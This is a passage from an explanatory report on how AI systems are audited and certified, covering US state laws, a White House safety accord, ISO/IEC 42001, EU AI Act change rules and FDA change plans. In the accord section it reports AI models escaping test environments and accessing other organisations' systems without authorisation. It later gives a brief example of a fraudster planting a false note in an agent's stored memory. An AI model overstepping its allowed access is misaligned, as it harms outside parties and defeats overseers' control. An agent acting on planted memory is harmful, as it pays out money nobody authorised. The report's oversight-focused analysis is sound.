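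Applicants submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. When the agency sets its criteria, it must consider whether an organisation has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Designated organisations may charge reasonable market rates but, as in Illinois, may not accept fees that depend on the result. The agency must also create procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example over misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. This resembles accreditation, with the state acting as UKAS does in the United Kingdom.

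No developer has to hire one of these organisations, but early drafts of SB 813 gave developers a strong incentive to. In the first draft, a developer whose AI system injured someone could defend itself in court by showing that an approved body had certified the system. Legislators then weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The final law makes an audit under the state's standards relevant to such a case but not conclusive. This prevents a lax auditor's certificate from defeating an injured person's claim by itself, but gives developers much less reason to pay for an audit.

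The law's definition of an audit also changed during drafting. One draft defined a covered audit as a check on whether an AI system or model meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version defines it as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For the refund agent, the first kind of audit would test whether it can be tricked into a £900 refund, while the second would check whether the retailer has a procedure for preventing that.

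A related California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors. An earlier version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the final version does not have that condition.

California's scheme could supply what the Illinois law lacks. A frontier developer could hire an organisation designated by California for its Illinois audit, and the designation would be good evidence of the auditor's competence. But California's criteria are due by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois requirement begins, so the first Illinois auditors may well start work before California has designated anyone.

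### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

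- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

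Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into technical systems or access them in unintended ways. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Mascellino notes that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed comparable incidents.

The accord originally had no dates. After the companies met with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the companies but none for the auditors to finish their work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards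 for those controls in place, and it will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

On this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards for the controls the auditor will assess. As in Illinois, the company writes those standards itself. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors a firmer basis for their assessments.

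The auditor's job is also unclear. In September the external auditor was to assess whether the controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean repeatedly testing the models themselves. The option of an "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty, since an evaluation, unlike an audit, needs no written requirement. One company could commission a long investigation and another a short review of documents, and both could claim to have kept their word.

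It is also not settled who is qualified to audit AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the question is still fair because an unaccredited auditor answers mainly to the company that hired it.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it, and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, argued that reducing the harms of AI requires legal liability, regulation, and changes to the race between developers.

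The accord probably won't exempt developers from the Illinois audit either. The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, but only if the federal document requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A voluntary promise to hire an auditor does not meet that condition.

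## How is a governance audit carried out, and what does it check?

A governance audit examines who is responsible for an organisation's AI, which procedures staff follow, and what records they keep. The Illinois law and the White House accord both call for auditors to assess a company's internal controls, but neither describes a method in detail. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 has an established method and runs in three-year cycles.

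Three standards shape the audit. The first is ISO/IEC 42001 itself, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces unchanged in *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024). The second, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets out how certification bodies should audit management systems of any kind, whether for quality, the environment or AI. It also has identical national editions, such as Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017). The third, ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for AI. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, warns that people sometimes assume ISO/IEC 42006 covers every AI audit. The standard applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001, so it doesn't cover a firm that attacks the refund agent to find its weaknesses.

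### Application and scope

Suppose the retailer wants a certificate that covers its refund agent. Its application describes the scope it wants, its sites, staff and technology, and any outsourced processes that affect whether it meets the requirements, which would include the rented model. The retailer must also name any consultant who has helped with its management system. The certification body then checks whether it has the expertise for the job, and may decline the application.

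The retailer decides what its management system covers. It might include customer service but leave out the hiring department, where software ranks job applicants. The certification body has to judge in its report whether the certified scope is appropriate, and the certificate must not describe that scope misleadingly or ambiguously. These rules should stop the retailer from implying that the certificate covers hiring, but they don't require it to include hiring.

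The two sides also have to settle what the auditors may see. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) requires the certification body to ask in advance whether the client will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the retailer refused to show the agent's logs because they contain customers' addresses, the certification body would have to decide whether it could audit properly without them. If it couldn't, the audit would have to wait until the retailer arranged access.

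### Stage 1: reading the documents

In stage 1, the auditors read the retailer's AI policy, risk assessment and other documents, and judge whether the retailer is ready for a full audit. They also talk to staff, and check that the retailer is planning and performing internal audits and management reviews. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes this stage as a review of documentation and design.

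The auditors tell the retailer about any weakness that could count as a nonconformity in stage 2. If the risk assessment omits the possibility that shoppers may try to trick the agent, the retailer can add it before stage 2. Serious gaps can postpone or cancel stage 2. The warning probably helps companies to improve, but a stage 2 audit that finds no nonconformities may partly reflect fixes made in the few weeks before it.

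### Stage 2: checking the practice

In stage 2, the auditors check whether the retailer does what its documents describe, and whether this is effective. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* says this stage typically takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, stage 2 takes place at the client's site, but remote access to electronic sites counts as on-site work. This suits the refund agent, because an auditor can inspect its settings, logs and payment records remotely.

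The standard's main methods are interviews, observation and the review of records. An auditor might ask the manager responsible for the agent what would make them switch it off, watch an employee approve a £250 refund, and review a sample of past refunds. The standard also permits other methods, so the auditor could try to trick the agent, but it doesn't require this.

The retailer agrees the dates in advance, learns who the auditors are in time to object to them, and normally provides a guide for each auditor. Old records therefore deserve more weight than anything staff demonstrate during the audit. An employee who usually approves refunds without reading them will read carefully while an auditor watches, but can't change the recorded times of last March's approvals.

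ISO/IEC 17021-1 also states that this kind of audit is not a legal compliance audit. The auditors judge whether the management system enables the retailer to meet its legal obligations. They would ask who tracks consumer law and how changes to it reach the agent's prompt, but they would not rule on whether the agent's refusals are lawful.

### Nonconformities and their correction

Suppose the auditors check 25 refunds above £200 and find two with no recorded approval. They must write down which requirement the retailer failed to meet and the evidence for it. They may not suggest the cause or a solution, because they would then be judging their own advice at the next visit.

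The retailer investigates and finds that its approval software failed one Sunday and that the refund tool paid out without waiting for approval. The retailer needs both a correction, which deals with the damage, and a corrective action, which removes the cause. For the correction, staff review every large refund paid that Sunday. For the corrective action, an engineer changes the tool to hold refunds whenever the approval software is down.

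ISO (2015) defines a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. A nonconformity can be major if there is significant doubt that the organisation has effective control of a process, or if several minor ones concern the same requirement. A lapse on one Sunday looks minor, but with two unapproved refunds in a sample of 25, there could be more among the refunds that weren't sampled, and a stricter auditor could reasonably call the finding major.

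The certification body must verify that the client has fixed a major nonconformity before it grants a certificate, but for a minor one it only has to accept the client's plan to fix it. A newly certified retailer may therefore have known, unfixed faults, and a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell how many. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by an American accreditation body, the certification body must repeat stage 2 if it can't verify the fix for a major nonconformity within six months of the end of that stage.

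### Decision, surveillance and renewal

The auditors recommend whether to grant certification, but someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit makes the decision. This is a useful check on an auditor who has become friendly with the client during the visit.

If the certification body grants the certificate on 1 March 2027, the first surveillance audit is due within 12 months and another about a year later. According to IAS, these audits always cover internal audits, management review, complaints, progress on earlier nonconformities, any changes, and how the client uses the certification mark. The Cloud Security Alliance says auditors focus on the standard's clauses about operation, performance evaluation and improvement, and check a sample of the controls. So an auditor might examine the retailer's checks on its model supplier in 2027 and not return to them until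 the recertification audit. The certification body can keep the certificate in force based on the audit team leader's positive conclusion, without a separate decision, unless the team finds something serious such as a major nonconformity.

Between visits, the certification body can audit with little or no notice to investigate complaints or respond to changes. If the retailer refuses a surveillance audit, the certification body must suspend the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the problem remains after that, it must withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope. Anyone may ask a certification body whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, so a buyer doesn't have to rely on a logo.

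Recertification requires another on-site audit, in which auditors review how the whole management system has performed since the last certification. The retailer must correct any major nonconformities before the old certificate expires in early 2030. If it misses that date, the certification body can restore the certificate within six months once the outstanding work is complete. After six months, the retailer must repeat at least stage 2.

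### What the certification body must show

ISO/IEC 17021-1 dates from 2015. ISO closed a review of it in March 2026, but its demands on auditors' competence are general ones, written for management systems of every kind. ISO/IEC 42006 is more specific. Each auditor needs:

- education or professional training to university level;
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work involving AI;
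- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management;
- at least ten days, or three full audits, of experience in auditing management systems within the past five years.

One year is little experience, and an auditor could have spent it on image recognition without learning much about how an agent with access to a payment system goes wrong. The team as a whole must therefore understand the client's technology and business and know every control in ISO/IEC 42001. ICAEW observes that one person rarely has all the necessary skills, which range from machine learning to ethics and law.

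Team leaders normally need experience of three supervised ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because the standard is new, ISO allows audits of information security management to count instead until the end of 2027. The person leading the retailer's audit still needs the year of AI-related work, but may never have audited a company's management of AI.

Qualified auditors may be in short supply. When BSI (2025) published the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, it cited a shortage of them and a risk of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It also reported that hundreds of UK firms offer AI assurance, many of which also develop AI. Verma and colleagues argue that auditors' tools and skills have not kept up with increasingly complex AI models. More firms are entering the market. O'Bannon (2026) reported in July 2026 that the accounting firm Aprio had been accredited to certify organizations on an international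 AI governance standard. But each new firm has to recruit from the same small pool of people who know both auditing and AI.

The impartiality rules mostly separate advice from auditing. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies to sell management system consultancy to clients they certify or to perform internal audits for them. An individual who has advised a client should not audit it for at least two years. For ISO/IEC 42001 clients, ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban to advice on AI, information security, data protection and risk management. It also forbids relabelling an internal audit as an "inspection" or "assessment", and it forbids outsourcing. Auditors may still lecture on public courses if they give only generic information. These are sensible precautions against auditors reviewing their own work, but the client still pays for the audit.

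Commercial pressure is also likely to shorten audits, since the easiest way for a certification body to undercut its rivals is to send fewer people for fewer days. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the body to work out how long a complete and effective audit would take, based on factors such as the client's complexity, outsourcing, risks and earlier results, and to record its reasons. ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on the calculation and a separate annex of worked examples. Time spent by trainees, interpreters and technical experts doesn't count towards the total. This prevents padding, but it also means a certification body must pay for any machine learning specialist it brings in on top of the full auditor time.

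### What the auditors check

Much of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the retailer to make a decision, write it down, act on it and review the results. Top management must assign responsibilities and adopt an AI policy that commits the company to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. An auditor would want to know who can switch off the refund agent, and whether that person knows it is their job.

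The retailer must also have a risk assessment method that gives consistent results when repeated. It uses this method to identify risks, estimate how bad and how likely they are, and compare them with its own criteria for acceptable risk. A separate AI system impact assessment covers how the agent's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society, and the retailer uses the results in its risk assessment. The retailer would probably consider fraud anyway, because fraud costs it money, but the impact assessment is meant to identify harm to other people as well, such as a shopper who needs a £150 refund to pay the rent and is wrongly refused.

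Next, the retailer chooses its controls. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, none of them automatically compulsory, and the retailer can add its own. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, with a reason for including or excluding each control. A retailer that rents its model might exclude the control on data for developing AI systems, but it would have trouble excluding the one on data quality. That control also covers the data used to operate a system, and a wrong delivery date in the order records could make the agent refuse a valid return.

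ISO requires the certificate to name the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. Buyers should ask to see that version, since two certified retailers may have adopted quite different controls. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the chosen controls to be available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a retailer has some room to refuse.

The supplier controls require the retailer to agree who is responsible for what, and to have a process for making sure its purchases fit its own approach to responsible AI. The auditor can check how the retailer chose its model supplier and how it responds to problems the supplier reports.

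Finally, the retailer must audit itself at planned intervals, using impartial auditors, and its top managers must review the results along with monitoring data and past nonconformities. The external auditors depend on this work because they see the company for only a few days a year. Most problems will be found only if the company looks for them the rest of the time.

The audit criteria include the retailer's own documented processes, so the retailer writes part of the specification, as a frontier developer does in Illinois. One retailer might accept wrongly refusing 3% of valid refunds while another sets the limit at 0.3%, and both could be certified. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of ISO/IEC 42001 with American and European frameworks, notes that under the standard, which risks count as high or unacceptable depends on context, contracts or the law. An auditor can object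 if the retailer has no criteria or ignores them, but has little basis for objecting that they are too lax.

### Existing, operating and working

"The retailer has a control for large refunds" can mean that the control exists, that staff used it throughout a period, or that it had the result the retailer wanted, and each meaning needs different evidence. The table shows what an auditor might accept for three controls on the refund agent. The retailer added the approval rule, and the other two controls come from the standard's list.

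| Control | It exists | It operated from January to June | It produced the wanted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve refunds above £200 | The written rule, and the permission settings on the refund tool | A random sample of large refunds, each with a named approver and a time before payment | A recheck of approved refunds against the orders, which finds that the retailer owed the money |
| The agent keeps event logs | The logging settings, and a rule on how long to keep logs | Logs for randomly chosen days, with no gaps and with totals that match the payment records | Staff take three old complaints and reconstruct from the logs why the agent decided as it did |
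| The retailer checks its model supplier | A written procedure, and a contract that says who must report what | Dated reviews, and records of what staff did after each notice from the supplier | Records of supplier faults that staff caught before customers met them, compared with those they missed |

A control can pass the first two columns and fail the last. Suppose one employee approves every large refund within two seconds. The approval rule exists, and every payment record has a name and a time on it, but the approvals stop no fraud. ISO/IEC 42001 states in a note to its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended effect.

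But the standard makes this difference easy to miss, because it defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. An audit report could call the retailer's management system effective based mainly on evidence that staff held their reviews on time, or on evidence that refund decisions improved. Accountants' SOC 2 reports are labelled to separate design (Type 1) from operation over a period (Type 2), whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no such label.

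The certificate is good evidence that the main controls exist and reasonable evidence that they operated, at least in the records the auditors sampled. It is weaker evidence about results. The retailer must monitor whether its controls work and consider corrective action if they don't. An auditor can therefore check that the retailer counts wrongly refused refunds and responds when the number rises, but the retailer usually produces that count itself. Auditors also have less evidence for new controls. If the retailer wrote its supplier procedure two months before stage 2, it can show only two months of records.

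### How much a sample can miss

Suppose 1% of the retailer's large refunds went out without approval. Each refund an auditor picks at random then has a 99% chance of having been approved, so the chance of finding no breaches in a sample of 25 is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. If 5% went out without approval, that chance is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. In general, with a breach rate of *p*, the chance of finding no breaches in a random sample of *n* records from a much larger set is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

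| Records in the sample | Chance of finding no breach if 1% breach the rule | If 5% do | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 28% | 7% |
| 60 | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A sample of 25 is therefore decent at catching a control that has broken down but poor at catching one that fails occasionally. Even if all 25 items pass, the breach rate could be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. Whether that matters depends on the rule. A few missing signatures on training records may be harmless, but breaches on 1% of large refunds could cost a lot of money, especially if fraudsters have worked out how to cause them.

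The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor picks files at random and recognises any breach in them. If the retailer's staff choose the files, the sample may show very little. If the auditor takes all 25 refunds from one week in May, the sample cannot include any from the Sunday in February when the approval software failed. Some breaches also leave no trace in the record, such as an approval given by someone using a colleague's login.

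An auditor could often avoid this problem for a rule like the £200 limit. The payment records are digital, so a short database query could list every refund above the limit that lacked an approval, and the retailer would have little reason to object to the cost. Sampling makes more sense when a person has to read each record and judge, for example, whether the agent's reason for refusing a refund was fair. But a small sample is also most likely to mislead here, because wrong refusals may be rare and concentrated in unusual cases.

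Standards Malaysia's text requires auditors to tell the client at the closing meeting that they worked from a sample, which introduces uncertainty, and to put a disclaimer in the report. But the report is confidential unless the client chooses to share it, and the certificate does not have to include the disclaimer. Outsiders who rely on the certificate most need this warning but are unlikely to see it.

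### Is it better to audit processes or systems?

The best argument for auditing processes is that the same processes will apply to systems that don't exist yet. Over the three years of its certificate, the retailer might release dozens of versions of the refund agent and launch a second agent to order stock. An auditor can't learn much about the stock agent by testing version 3 of the refund agent. Evidence that the retailer assesses risks before each launch, sets criteria for testing and follows up complaints gives some reason to expect it to handle the stock agent competently too.

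A process audit can also find faults that no test of the agent would reveal. For example, customers may have been reporting wrong refusals to an inbox that nobody reads, which an auditor can discover in minutes by asking to see the last ten complaints. A single audit can cover every AI system in the scope, which matters to a company with thirty of them.

The counterargument is that a good process can still produce a bad system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for assessing AI that controls physical machines, both stress that the certificate does not establish that a particular system is safe. The retailer could follow all its procedures and still release an agent that mishandles gift returns because nobody thought to test them. The certificate would remain valid, and the auditors would have done their job properly.

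Which argument is stronger depends on who is asking. A shoe manufacturer about to sign a five-year contract with the retailer has good reason to care about the retailer's management, since it will be dealing with a different agent by year five. A shopper with faulty boots only cares about the agent answering today, so a few hundred test refunds would be more useful to them than the certificate.

The two kinds of audit can be combined. ISO allows a product certification scheme to reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks. *CEDAR-42001* keeps the auditor's verdict on each requirement and adds a separate diagnosis of what the evidence implies about the AI system itself. It tests this approach retrospectively on an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) uses a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that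 works like a long questionnaire about a single system. Assessors go through the system's technical characteristics step by step, then use the evidence to argue that it meets each requirement for trustworthiness. For the refund agent, they would ask how often it refuses valid returns, a question that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can leave to the retailer.

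## When does a change to a certified system require a new assessment?

The retailer will change its refund agent many times during the three years its certificate lasts. Companies normally handle such changes through an internal procedure called change control, and an auditor later checks a sample of the records. Some rules also require a new assessment after certain changes, but the company that made the change usually decides whether it is big enough to require one.

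### An ordinary change, step by step

Suppose the returns manager wants the agent to stop accepting shoes that customers have worn outdoors. This needs only a one-line edit to the prompt, which would go through change control like this:

1. The manager requests the change in writing and gives a reason.
2. An engineer reviews its likely impact, and points out that customers who return faulty shoes have usually worn them.
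3. Staff test the new prompt on several hundred past cases, including faulty shoes.
4. A named person who didn't write the edit approves it on the basis of the results.
5. The new prompt handles 5% of conversations for two days, and then all of them.
6. Staff keep the old prompt ready, so that they can roll back if complaints rise.
7. The retailer files a record of all this.

*Change Control for AI* (2026), an article by the software vendor Kovrr, describes most of these steps as normal practice in regulated industries. The phased release comes from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35*, part of an Australian government standard for AI. *Statement 35* also calls for recording the reason for each change. Risk Ledger's *Network Trace*, a questionnaire for suppliers, includes a question on whether they have a rollback plan and notify clients when an AI model changes.

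The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate* explains that AI systems need more thorough regression testing than ordinary software, because a small change in parameters or test data can have a large effect. Regression testing means rerunning old tests to see whether something that used to work has broken. For example, an edit about worn shoes might also make the agent stricter about late returns. FINOS, an open-source group for the finance industry, wants companies to sort changes into types and decide in advance which tests each type needs and what counts as a pass. Otherwise, a team close to its release date can decide after seeing the results that eight failures out of 400 are acceptable.

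### What an auditor samples

For each change in the sample, the auditor asks for the paperwork. myctrl.tools' *Conduct pre-deployment testing*, an unofficial copy of one AIUC-1 requirement, lists typical evidence: test results with a severity rating for each problem, a risk assessment, and a sign-off with reasons. The auditor can check that the approval came after the test and before the release, and that staff released the version they had tested.

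It is better for the auditor to sample changes from the history of the live system, such as every version of the prompt file, and look for the approval behind each one. A sample from the retailer's list of change requests cannot include a change that somebody made without a request.

Even this can miss changes in behaviour. Kovrr points out that change control assumes somebody initiates each change. It notes that retraining can alter an AI system's behaviour without altering its code, a provider can revise a hosted model without telling anyone, and a new document in a store the system consults can change its answers. If the refund agent looks up the returns policy in a shared folder, an employee who rewrites the policy changes the agent's behaviour without releasing anything. Kovrr adds that auditors who ask for the record of a behaviour change often find that none exists.

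Records can also be complete even when approval was careless. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns that teams may stop reviewing an AI system's decisions critically because they assume the model is right. An auditor who found a year of approvals without a rejection or query would have good reason to interview the approver.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the Act's definition covers changes made after the system has gone on the market or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose that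 the assessment covered.

myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* requires a new assessment after a substantial change, even if the provider doesn't plan to distribute the modified system further. The new assessment may take less work than the first, since the Commission's guide to EU product rules lets providers reuse tests and documents on aspects that the change did not affect. For most stand-alone uses, such as hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. It can therefore decide that a change is not substantial, or reassess and pass its own system, without outside review.

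In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then starts using the tool to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider of the modified tool, with a provider's legal duties.

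CERRE finds these variants harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the tool on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts performance between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly.

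The Act's wording adds to the difficulty. Under the definition, a change counts if compliance *is* affected, but Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, refers to a change that *may* affect compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A provider that changed the operating system, retested everything and found no difference could rely on the definition to avoid a new assessment, but a strict regulator could cite the recital to require one. As of June 2026, the European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

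The phased release in step 5 raises another problem for high-risk systems. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE thinks a vendor's trial of a new version on 5% of live job applications could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, which might already need a new assessment.

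### Changes planned in advance

The Act exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) requires the provider to have determined the changes at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The maker of the hiring tool could document that the tool will adjust its rankings based on recruiters' feedback, and set limits on how much its accuracy may change. Switching to a new model is not learning of this kind, so the maker would probably have to rely on the definition's general exception for changes it had foreseen or planned.

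The more changes the first assessment covers, the fewer new assessments a provider will need, so providers have a reason to plan broadly. CERRE calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice. But assessors in 2027 cannot test a model that its supplier will train in 2029. They can usefully examine only the method the provider will use to check the new model when it arrives.

### Older systems with an unchanged design

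High-risk systems already on the market when the Act's rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the exemption covers a type and model, so a provider that lawfully placed at least one unit on the market before the rules applied can continue to sell others of the same type and model without additional obligations.

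A rule that depends on whether a system has changed is easier to apply to a medical scanner than to hosted software. An inspector can compare a scanner sold in 2026 with one sold in 2029, but a hiring tool that its maker updates every week has no separate units to compare. An exempt system may also never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, in which case its maker has no list of planned changes to point to.

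The exemption could also discourage repairs. Suppose the maker of an exempt hiring tool discovers that the tool ranks older applicants too low. If fixing the problem requires a significant redesign, the tool would lose its exemption.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer can ask it to approve a plan for later changes at the same time. This is a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device contain:

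- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

For example, the manufacturer of a hypothetical device that looks for fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of X-ray machine. The protocol might require a test on 2,000 images that the developers kept out of training, and forbid release if the new version misses more fractures than the old one. The impact assessment would address whether improving accuracy on the new machines could reduce it on older ones, and how the test would reveal this.

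*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make each covered change without a new marketing application. A change outside the plan may still need one, such as extending the fracture device to children if its plan covered only adults. An early real case is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications.

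The FDA's approach has two advantages over the AI Act's exemption for stand-alone systems. An outside reviewer reads the plan, so a manufacturer can't write "we will improve the model" and call every later change planned. The manufacturer also commits to a pass mark before it knows how the new version will score. But the manufacturer still runs the tests for each update, and the FDA depends on the manufacturer to run those tests properly.

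The retailer could write a similar plan for its refund agent. It might promise to adopt a new model version only if the agent refused no more than 1% of valid refunds in a fixed set of 1,000 cases, and ask its auditor to review that promise. Such a plan would suit routine model updates, which the retailer knows will come, better than an unexpected request from marketing to let the agent offer discounts.

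### ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. The organisation must also repeat its risk and impact assessments when it proposes a significant change, but the standard lets it judge which changes are significant. Certified clients must tell their certification body about major changes to the management system or its scope. A new prompt changes the agent rather than the management system, so the certificate remains valid.

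SOC 2's current criteria require a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. For a Type 2 report, the accountant samples changes from the period under review. A later change doesn't reopen the report, because the report covers only that period. The next audit will cover the change.

AIUC-1 is the most specific of the three about AI. Its July 2026 text is included in AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard requires a company to document which changes need formal approval and to name a person accountable for each. Its examples are the choice of model, material changes to the main prompt, adding or removing guardrails, changes to the user's workflow, and other changes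 with a material effect, such as a 10% rise or fall in test performance. The company must test these changes internally before release and review its decisions on them every quarter.

The 10% example is circular, because the company has to test a change to find out whether the change must be tested. The threshold is also generous. Suppose the refund agent decides 97% of cases correctly and an edit reduces this to 88%. Accuracy has fallen by just over 9%, so the edit wouldn't need approval, but the share of wrong decisions has risen from 3% to 12%. A retailer that bases its threshold on the error rate would catch this much earlier.

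AIUC-1 does not require a new audit after any particular type of change. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, however, AIUC lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess the affected parts of a system, including changes to tools, transaction authority, approval thresholds, memory, customer population and interaction with other agents. None of these is among the standard's examples of changes that need approval, though some might qualify as changes to the workflow.

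### Seven changes to the refund agent

Suppose the retailer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate, all covering the refund agent. SOC 2 requires the retailer to record, test and approve every change it makes to the agent, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment for any significant change. The table shows what AIUC-1 adds, and what the AI Act would require if refunds were a high-risk use, which they are not.

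| Change | What AIUC-1 adds | New assessment, if the EU's high-risk rules applied | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit on worn shoes | Approval and an internal test, if the edit is material | Only if unplanned and it affects compliance | Which edits are material |
| Model update by the supplier | Approval and an internal test, if the retailer chooses the new version | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it | Whether an update under the same version name counts as the retailer's change |
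| New tool for issuing vouchers | Limits on what the tool can do; outside testing of tool use at least every three months | Likely, if the tool was unplanned and brings new risks | Whether the certificate covers the tool before outside testers have tried it |
| Refund limit raised from £200 to £500 | Transaction caps, but no stated maximum; outside testing as above | Possible, because staff now approve fewer refunds | How big an increase is significant |
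| Stored memory of past conversations | Limits on lasting access to customer data | Likely when first added, if unplanned and it affects compliance | Whether each new memory is a change, and whether storing it counts as learning |
| Service in Polish | Approval and an internal test, if it changes the workflow or test results | Uncertain, because the purpose is the same but more people are affected | Whether tests in English are enough |
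| Messages with a courier's agent | Logs of the connection; outside testing as above | Uncertain when the risk comes from two systems together | Who must record later changes to the courier's agent |

The higher refund limit shows why a test score alone is a poor trigger for a new assessment. The agent might decide as many cases correctly as before, so a 10% threshold would not trigger one. But its largest possible mistake now costs two and a half times as much, and no employee sees refunds between £200 and £500 before they are paid.

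Stored memory is a difficult case because the agent keeps changing after release. A fraudster could tell the agent in March that a manager has waived their returns deadline, then use the stored note to get a refund in June. The retailer would have a record of switching memory on, and perhaps a log of the conversation, but no change record for the note.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the retailer edits the prompt five times in a year, and each edit reduces the share of correct decisions by two percentage points, from 97% at the start to 87% at the end. If staff compare each version only with the previous one, no edit comes near a 10% threshold, and the auditor will find five properly approved changes.

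CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider, as a backstop, periodically checking whether a series of minor updates has together become a substantial modification. It also wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit from keeping routine updates outside the rules. Still, the concern is reasonable, since requiring a full assessment for every prompt edit would lead providers to make fewer edits, including useful ones.

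The retailer could solve part of the problem by comparing every new version with the one the auditor examined. It would have to keep the test cases and the certified version's answers, because the supplier may withdraw the old model. It should also compare each kind of case separately, because an edit that helps with gift returns but harms customers with faulty shoes could leave the average unchanged.

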